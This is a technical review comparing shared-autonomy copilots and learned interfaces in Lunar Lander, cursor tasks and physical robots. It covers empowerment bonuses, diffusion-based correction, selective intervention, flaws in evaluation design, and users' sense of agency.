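### What the lander score measures

In both lander data sets, Reddy and colleagues reduced the state to the lander's horizontal position. The score therefore excludes height, speed and tilt, and doesn't distinguish a landing from a crash in the same place.

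Leaving out speed also makes the one-step result harder to interpret. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second, too short for a single command to move the lander much, so the change in position mostly reflects the speed the lander already had. If a player has been holding down the left key for some time, the lander is drifting left and the latest command is also "left". The command then matches the movement even if it has had no effect yet. Some of the measured influence may therefore be momentum from earlier commands.

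The whole-flight score has a different weakness, because a command can be informative about the landing place by revealing the player's goal, whether or not it helps the lander get there. A copilot could work out the goal from the first few commands, fly there by itself and ignore everything the player does afterwards. The later commands would still earn a high score, because the player keeps steering towards the flags and the lander arrives there. A long horizon therefore can't distinguish a copilot that gives the player control from one that correctly guesses what they want, and the robot that carries a person down a hallway would also score well.

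A whole-flight horizon also reduces the amount of data. It pairs every command in a flight with the same final position, so the 2018 study provides only 30 final positions per player in each condition, however many commands the player gave.

### Learning to correct a rotated mouse

Ranking existing interfaces is easier than building a new one, because an algorithm that maximizes a score may raise it in ways that don't help anyone. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a deliberately awkward mouse.

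The participants had to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to a random target. The position of the mouse set the cursor's speed and direction, but the interface first rotated the direction by a fixed angle. At 90 degrees, for example, steering up moved the cursor sideways. In one phase, each participant tried five random angles, with ten attempts at each. In the other phase, an algorithm chose the angles. It tried five at random, scored each from ten attempts, and fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of untried angles. It then used the model to choose the next angle, and repeated the process for up to 30 angles, or 300 attempts. Half an hour of training was enough. The algorithm never received the target or the cursor's distance from it.

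People got much closer to the target with the learned interface than with the random ones, and performed nearly as well as a program that always moved straight to it. Early on, they often set off in the wrong direction or got stuck at the edge of the screen. After 150 attempts, they tended to move in straight lines. Across people and angles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance, about twice the average correlation in the recorded data.

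The algorithm usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. The participants' comments help explain the 180-degree result. One wrote that with a 180-degree rotation they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. Another found angles close to 0 or 180 degrees easier than those near 90 or 270.

This is the best evidence that the score responds to intuitiveness as well as influence. Away from the edges, every rotation gives the person the same influence, since each mouse position produces its own cursor movement. If only influence mattered, nothing would have led the algorithm to favour 0 or 180 degrees. The formula doesn't fully explain the preference, because the term for noisy commands cancels. One possible reason is that confused people spent more time stuck at the edge of the screen, where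 different commands have the same result. The rough estimator may also have detected consistent behaviour more easily. Repeating the mouse test without screen edges would help separate these explanations.

Practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants had up to 300 attempts with the learned interface but only 50 with the random ones, and as the algorithm settled, they practised with nearly the same angle each time. Reddy and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the two phases, but that doesn't remove this difference. Giving a third group one fixed random angle for 300 attempts would show how much of the improvement comes from familiarity. However, practice can't easily explain why the algorithm chose 0 and 180 degrees. People also learned more slowly and did worse with random angles even over the same ten attempts.

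When a person and a machine adapt to each other, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their joint performance. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, makes this point about a study of interfaces controlled by muscle signals. The recordings show how the person and the machine behave together, but in general more than one account of how the person adapts can fit the same recordings.

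The participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were less clear than their performance:

| Statement | Random interfaces | Learned interface | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control | 4.08 | 4.92 | above 0.05 |
| The system responded as I expected | 4.17 | 4.75 | above 0.05 |
| The system improved over time | 3.33 | 5.83 | below 0.01 |
| I improved over time | 5.58 | 6.08 | above 0.05 |

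Participants noticed that the interface improved, but the study doesn't establish that they felt more in control. It had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The AvE survey also didn't establish that people felt more in control, after correction for multiple questions.

The algorithm also had only one number to learn, and any designer could have supplied it. The baseline was random rotations, so the result shows that the algorithm can recover a usable mouse, but not that it can improve on an ordinary one.

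### Landing with hand gestures

In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. No standard mapping exists from finger positions to thrusters. The interface converted four numbers, the distances from the thumb tip to each of the other fingertips, into settings for the main engine and the side thrusters. The algorithm had to learn the eight numbers that define this conversion.

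The first mappings were random. Some required uncomfortable hand positions, and in others a tiny movement abruptly switched the action. After 200 flights, the player could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed successfully. The Reddy, Levine and Dragan project page describes the result more strongly, as an interface that enables the user to land between the flags without crashing, but the paper's "occasionally" is more informative.

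In the learned mapping, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and slightly curling all the fingers fired the main engine. Touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, so the player alternated between the right thruster and this combination, which brought the lander down without tipping it over. A designer would probably have tried to give each thruster its own gesture, and might not have found this solution.

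The experiment shows that the method can produce a workable interface for a difficult game without a landing reward. Reddy and colleagues averaged the success rate over three training runs, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But all three had the same player, who had helped to invent the method and knew what it rewarded. Such a player might unintentionally give unusually clear and consistent commands. Someone with limited hand movement, for whom this kind of interface could be most useful, might need much longer or end up with a mapping that doesn't work.

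Neither live test involved a copilot. In both, the interface used only the person's command and ignored the state of the cursor or lander, so it couldn't detect that the lander was falling too fast and slow it down. It learned a mapping from gestures to actions and applied it every time. A one-step score suits such an interface because a good translation makes each command take effect at once. It suits a copilot much less well, because a copilot may have to block a command now to keep the pilot flying.

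Scaling the method up to a copilot would also require a different learning algorithm. Scoring each mapping took ten flights, so 200 flights tested only 20 mappings. That can be enough to tune eight numbers, but the neural network in the 2018 copilot had two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between those layers alone. Reddy and colleagues call the small size of their interfaces the main limitation of the experiments and suggest a more data-efficient form of deep reinforcement learning. A copilot trained that way would still need a suitable horizon, and neither live test shows how to choose one.

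## Other copilots, in the same game and on physical robots

Researchers have tested several other kinds of copilot on Lunar Lander, and these provide a comparison for the empowerment copilot's 33 per cent landing rate. None uses empowerment, but most, like AvE, do not need a list of candidate goals, so they are direct alternatives to it.

The most similar copilot is the one from 2018 whose control-sharing rule Du and colleagues adopted. Reddy and colleagues trained it on a task reward, first without a pilot and then on the flights of each of their 12 players, so each player had a slightly different copilot. They present the success rates only in a graph, but Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, put the players' rates with the copilot at between 30 and 80 per cent. Reddy, Dragan and Levine write on their project page that people rarely beat the game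 alone. Even the lowest assisted rate is close to the average with the empowerment copilot, but the 2018 players' lander had sturdier legs.

### Correcting only what is unsafe

Schaff and Walter built a copilot that adds a correction, a_r, to the player's command, a_h, so the lander receives a_h + a_r. Training minimizes the average size of the correction while keeping the expected total of a safety reward above a minimum set by the designer. The safety reward penalizes crashing, leaving the screen and burning fuel, and has an extra term that favours slow, upright flight. It does not include the landing site.

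Suppose a player pushes the side thruster to 0.8, and anything above 0.5 would tip the lander over. The copilot should add −0.3, because a larger correction would take away control without making the flight safer. Minimizing the correction therefore gives the copilot an incentive to stop helping. With the AvE bonus, however, the copilot keeps receiving the reward as long as the lander stays in the air.

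This copilot needs a pilot to correct while it trains. Schaff and Walter recorded nine novices, trained a program to imitate each of them, and trained the copilot with all nine programs. They also trained copilots with Laggy and Noisy pilots much like those in the AvE simulations. The imitation programs crashed on 98.8 per cent of flights with the copilot trained with the Laggy pilot, but on 1.5 per cent with the copilot trained with imitation programs. Du and colleagues trained both copilots for their human study with a Laggy pilot, which may have been a poor substitute for people.

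Sixteen people then each made 20 flights with the imitator-trained copilot and 20 with a placebo that changed nothing. With the copilot, they landed 90 per cent of the time on average, and every one did significantly better than with the placebo. The imitators had landed only 0.3 per cent of the time with the same copilot. The copilot had stopped them from crashing, but they probably couldn't use the extra time to steer to the site, as real people could.

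The 16 players also used this copilot to fly to a target in mid-air, a task it had never trained on, and each again succeeded significantly more often with help. AvE has had no comparable test in the lander game.

In this game, a simple penalty for speed and tilt could probably replace the empowerment bonus, since Schaff and Walter's copilot had no landing reward, while the AvE copilot had both a landing reward and the bonus. But the designers had to know beforehand that slow, upright flight is safe, and the equivalent rule is less obvious for many other machines.

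Hovering can still occur when the copilot's corrections are limited. In a simulated quadrotor task, the copilot trained with a Laggy pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23.4 to 0.8 per cent, but also cut the success rate from 67.6 to 6.0 per cent. Of sixteen people who flew the same quadrotor with an imitator-trained copilot, eleven crashed significantly less often and seven succeeded significantly more often. Schaff and Walter note that the copilot often overrode commands to steady the drone, so more flights ran out of time. Hovering is therefore a general risk of rewarding stability, whether or not the reward is empowerment.

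### Pulling commands towards demonstrations

The copilot in *To the Noise and Back* learns from recordings of successful flights and needs no reward. It uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples. The copilot first mixes noise into the player's command:

x = √(1 − v) a + √v ε,

where a is the command, ε is a random number from a standard bell curve, and v, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. The network then removes the noise, which turns x into an action like those in the recordings for the lander's current state.

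Suppose the recordings for some state contain only full left (−1) and full right (+1), equally often, and the player pushes the stick gently to the right (0.4). If the network removes noise perfectly, the lander goes full right 96 per cent of the time when v is 0.05, 77 per cent when v is 0.2, and 52 per cent when v is 0.9. At 0.9, the copilot almost ignores the player. The designer has to choose v, just as AvE's designer has to choose c_emp.

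Seventeen people each made ten test flights with this copilot and ten without it, and nobody told them which was which. They landed 3 of 170 flights without the copilot (1.76 per cent) and 55 of 170 with it (32.35 per cent). The share of flights that ended in a crash or off the screen fell from 98 to 61 per cent with the copilot.

Simulated pilots gained much more than people did. The Laggy pilot's success rate rose from 21 to 75 per cent and the Noisy pilot's from 21 to 68 per cent. Simulated pilots thus gave far too high an estimate of people's results here, while Schaff and Walter's imitators gave one that was far too low.

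A pilot that gave no commands landed 27 per cent of the time with the copilot and crashed or left the screen on 19 per cent of flights. People landed only slightly more often and crashed or left the screen three times as often, so their commands seem to have done harm as well as good. The copilot did not harm the performance of an expert pilot, which landed 78 per cent of the time alone and 79 per cent with help. The AvE results don't include an expert pilot.

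In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a copilot of this type on Lunar Lander. Correcting one command by removing noise took 10 to 19 milliseconds, and a step of the game lasts 20. They trained a second network to make the correction in a single pass, which took 1 to 2 milliseconds. A simulated Laggy pilot landed 40 per cent of the time alone, 76 per cent with the older copilot and 91 per cent with the better version of the new one. However, they describe the landing pad as fixed, so their copilot could have learned its position from the demonstrations without using the pilot's commands. Other recent diffusion copilots plan a whole sequence of actions that continues the person's latest commands.

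### Stepping in only when every goal would benefit

A diffusion copilot alters good commands as well as bad ones. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, the copilot suggests an action at every step, and a separate rule decides whether to use it. The rule relies on an expert program's estimates of how valuable each action is for each possible goal. With G possible goals, the copilot's advantage is

A = (1/G) Σ sign[Q(s, a_c, g) − Q(s, a_p, g)],

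where a_c is the copilot's suggestion, a_p is the pilot's command and g is a goal. The sign is +1 if the suggestion is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. The suggestion replaces the command only when A equals 1, which means that it is better for every goal.

The lander in this study had nine possible landing sites. If the pilot steers right and the copilot's suggestion is better for eight of the nine, A is (8 − 1) / 9 = 0.78, and the pilot's command goes through because the pilot may want the ninth site. If the pilot is about to tip the lander over, the suggestion is better for all nine and the copilot steps in.

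Like the empowerment bonus, this rule is meant to keep a pilot out of situations that are bad whatever the goal. But it judges a situation by the expected success at each goal, so it doesn't favour hovering over landing. It also needs a program that can already do the task and a set of goals to compare.

Eight people flew 90 times alone, 90 times with an always-on diffusion copilot and 90 times with the selective one, without knowing which they had:

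| Outcome | Alone | Always-on copilot | Selective copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The selective copilot allowed more crashes than the always-on one, but it almost eliminated timeouts and landings in the wrong place. With the always-on copilot, 28 per cent of flights ended in one of those two ways, which suggests that it often kept players from going where they wanted.

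Players differed widely when they flew alone, with a spread of 16.8 percentage points around the average of 14.0. This spread is labeled as the standard error in the results, but it is almost certainly the standard deviation. With eight players, a standard error of 16.8 would require a standard deviation of about 48 points, which is impossible with an average this low.

Too much help hurt performance even more in a second task, in which simulated pilots moved a two-jointed arm to targets. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone, none with the always-on copilot, and 18.8 again with the selective copilot. A noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3 targets a minute with the selective copilot, and to 2.9 when the real goals were unavailable and the rule used made-up ones. The method can therefore work without a correct goal list, though it helps less.

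The designers of this copilot write that AvE typically performs worse than methods that infer the person's goal, because it doesn't directly help the person reach that goal. They did not test AvE themselves. In the gridworld trials, AvE did worse than goal inference when the goal list was short and correct, but better when the list was long or wrong.

### Why the landing rates don't rank the copilots

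The table sets the human results side by side.

| Copilot | Players | Test flights each, per condition | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | What training required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 12 | 30 | Graph only | 30–80%, depending on player | Task reward |
| Schaff and Walter | 16 | 20 | Graph only | 90% | Safety reward, recordings of novices |
| *To the Noise and Back* | 17 | 10 | 1.76% | 32.35% | Demonstrations |
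| *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, always on | 8 | 90 | 14.0% | 68.2% | Demonstrations |
| *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, selective | 8 | 90 | 14.0% | 91.7% | Demonstrations, expert's value estimates |
| Du and colleagues, plain | 20 | 50 | Not reported | 17% | Task reward |
| Du and colleagues, empowerment | 20 | 50 | Not reported | 33% | Task reward, simulator for the variance bonus |

A ranking of the copilots would be misleading, because the two always-on diffusion copilots have essentially the same design, yet people landed 32 per cent of the time with one and 68 per cent with the other. That 36-point gap is more than twice the difference between the plain and empowerment copilots. The later study set the noise to 0.2, on a scale where 1 erases the command, while the earlier one had used 0.4 in its simulated lander tests. Players in the later study were also better without help.

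The controls also differed. Players in the studies by Reddy and colleagues and by Du and colleagues chose among six commands, while players in the others could vary the thrust continuously. Being able to fire a thruster at 30 per cent, rather than only switch it on or off, gives a player finer control but also more ways to make mistakes.

The 2018 lander had sturdier legs, so it survived some touchdowns that would have been crashes in another study. Schaff and Walter point this out and describe their comparison with the 2018 results as not strict.

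Practice ranged from ten flights with each copilot in *To the Noise and Back* to 25 flights in the AvE study. The IDA players made 270 test flights in all, so they had far more time to improve during the experiment. The copilots' training differed even more. Du and colleagues trained theirs for 500 flights, or at most half a million steps, before people flew with it. Schaff and Walter trained theirs for 100 million steps, at least 200 times as many. Training time could account for a large part of the gap between 33 and 90 per cent.

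Differences within a study are safer to interpret than differences between studies because the players and the game stay the same. The always-on and selective copilots in the IDA study differ by 23.5 points, and the plain and empowerment copilots differ by 16. We still can't tell from these differences which improvement is larger in general, because the always-on copilot was already much stronger than the plain one. A fair test would have the same people use the empowerment copilot, Schaff and Walter's copilot and the selective diffusion copilot in one version of the game, with equal training.

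The last column matters when choosing a method for a new machine. Diffusion copilots learn without a reward, but in the lander studies their demonstrations came from expert programs that were trained with one. The selective copilot's training set held 10 million examples. Schaff and Walter's copilot needs neither demonstrations of success nor a landing reward, but it does need recordings of people attempting the task. AvE needs no demonstrations, but for Lunar Lander it did need a reward for landing.

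### Help on physical machines

Du and colleagues tested AvE only in simulation. Studies of other copilots show what changes when the machine is real.

Reddy and colleagues had four people land a small quadrotor on a pad within 30 seconds, with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The pilots could see only the view from the drone's camera, which made the pad hard to find. The copilot knew where the pad was, but not which object the pilot had to film. Each pilot made 20 flights alone and 20 with the copilot.

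People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently did so with the copilot's help, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The researchers still call the evidence "mainly anecdotal" because there were only four pilots. People and the copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often.

The pilot and copilot in this experiment mostly took turns. The researchers set the tolerance so that the pilot's command went through unchanged whenever the pilot pressed a key, and the copilot flew the rest of the time. Pilots typically turned the drone to face the object, then let the copilot fly to the pad. Taking turns suits a task with two separate parts, but it would suit Lunar Lander less well, because steering and staying upright happen at the same time.

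The quadrotor study also shows one way to train a copilot for a machine that cannot be reset to an arbitrary state. The researchers first trained it in a crude simulator that treated the drone as a single point and left out wind and sensor errors, then adjusted it with data from real flights. A designer could compute a variance bonus in such a simulator, but without wind, the bonus would not reflect where noise makes the real drone hardest to control.

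In *To the Noise and Back*, 14 people used a video feed and a game controller to make an industrial robot arm place a ring on one of two posts. They succeeded on 89 per cent of attempts alone and on all attempts with the diffusion copilot, and the average attempt fell from 209 steps to 144. There were only two posts and people usually succeeded alone, so the copilot mainly made them faster.

Sun and colleagues chose a harder task. Ten people used a handheld controller to make a robot arm put pegs into holes with about 5 millimetres to spare. They could see the scene only through a side camera, which made depth hard to judge. Successes rose from 40 to 50 of 60 attempts (66.7 to 83.3 per cent). If the attempts were independent, this difference would be borderline statistically significant. The demonstrations took two operators one hour to record, so for an arm like this, collecting demonstrations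 may be easier than writing a reward.

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, a copilot that adds corrections to a person's commands improved success by up to 30 per cent in fine manipulation. It steadied the angle of the tool and amplified rotations that were having the right effect. Participants reported a lower workload and greater satisfaction. Amplifying a useful command gives the person more influence over the machine, which is the aim of empowerment-based methods, although this copilot was not rewarded for increasing that influence.

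### Goal inference without a written list

The original argument for empowerment was that goal inference fails when the person's goal is missing from the list of candidate goals. Several newer systems don't use such a list, but they can still omit a goal.

In diffusion copilots, for example, the demonstrations can act as an unwritten list of goals. *To the Noise and Back* assumes that whatever the person wants to do has some probability under the demonstrations. If every recorded flight lands on a pad, the copilot may pull the lander back towards the pad when a player wants to land on the flat ground beside it. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that a copilot trained only on clean expert movements could reject safe but unconventional ones. More varied recordings would help, but they make it harder for the copilot to tell skill from error.

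*Assistron* (2026) starts from a model that already covers many tasks. This *vision-language-action model* is a large network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. It supplies probabilities for the robot's next action, and the person's input updates them. The person can state the goal aloud, so the designer doesn't have to predict it.

Participants rated this system significantly quicker, easier to use and less demanding than a joystick, and were more willing to use it again. But they rated it significantly lower on trust and on an item labelled "Wanted". The model on its own scored worst on the positive items because it often failed to complete the task. Combining the model with human control therefore made up for some of its failures.

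*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) addresses another weakness of goal inference, its fixed model of how people act. It trains the estimate of the person's goal and the assistance together, so that errors in one can affect how the other is learned. Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets, making 4,320 recorded movements across five kinds of assistance and three layouts with different goals and obstacles. Each layout had a definite set of goals, so the experiment is better suited to testing how well a system infers a person's goal than how well it handles an unforeseen one.

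The design of *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) comes closer to the original problem. Twelve people moved and stacked objects with a robot in versions of the tasks that resembled its training data and versions that did not. The study compares no help, a constant equal share of control, help that grows with the system's confidence about what the person intends, and a new method that also accounts for capability. The unfamiliar versions are important because a system can be confident and wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on. Everyone did the unassisted condition first, so practice could explain part of any advantage that the three kinds of help have over it.

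These systems weaken the case for avoiding goal inference, since designers can now estimate a user's goal without a fixed list of candidates. The estimate can still be confidently wrong, and an empowerment term could still be useful as a fallback when it is unreliable. None of the three studies combines goal inference and empowerment in this way.

### Better performance, less sense of agency

A copilot that increases a person's influence may still leave them feeling less in control. In their 24-person robot-arm study, Collier and colleagues set the robot's share of control at five levels, from 0, where the person steered alone, to 1, where the robot chose the direction. After trying these levels, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

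As the robot's share increased, their ratings fell and the arm took a shorter path, which was the measure of performance. Across all attempts, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52), so differences in one accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the other.

Part of this result follows from the study's design. The researchers gave the robot the goal, and it always headed straight there, so giving it more control was almost certain to shorten the path. A copilot that had to work out the goal would sometimes have lengthened the path. The correlation also doesn't show that better performance makes people feel less in control, because the robot's share of control affected both.

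The loss of agency is harder to dismiss, because people felt less in control even though the joystick still set the speed and the arm stopped when they let go. Most could also tell two levels of help apart when the robot's share differed by 0.2, but not when it differed by 0.1.

In a second part of the study, participants could set the robot's share with a dial. The average setting was at or near one half in 54 per cent of 192 attempts, and people turned the help off in only 5 per cent. But the dial started at one half, which may have drawn people towards that setting, and in two thirds of the attempts they did not change it after starting. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how much help people would ask for without a default.

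Empowerment over a long horizon depends on how strongly a person's actions affect where the machine ends up, while the person's sense of agency depends partly on whether the machine's immediate movement matches the command. A copilot can therefore raise empowerment and lower the sense of agency, as the 2018 lander copilot did when it blocked commands to prevent crashes. AvE's variance bonus does not directly protect either one.

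The trade-off between performance and agency can be avoided. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, players rated how much they believed their inputs affected the lander's path. With the selective copilot, they landed more than six times as often as they did alone, yet their ratings were similar to those for flying alone and significantly higher than those for the always-on copilot. Collier and colleagues cite research on driving in which help with slowing down eased the conflict between performance and agency, which is encouraging for a copilot that mainly slows the descent.

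The kind of help may therefore matter more than the amount. Collier and colleagues' robot pulled people towards a goal throughout the movement, while the selective copilot intervened only when a command was bad for every goal. Collier and colleagues recruited participants from the general population, and they warn that people with disabilities, who would be the main users of an assistive arm, may experience agency differently.
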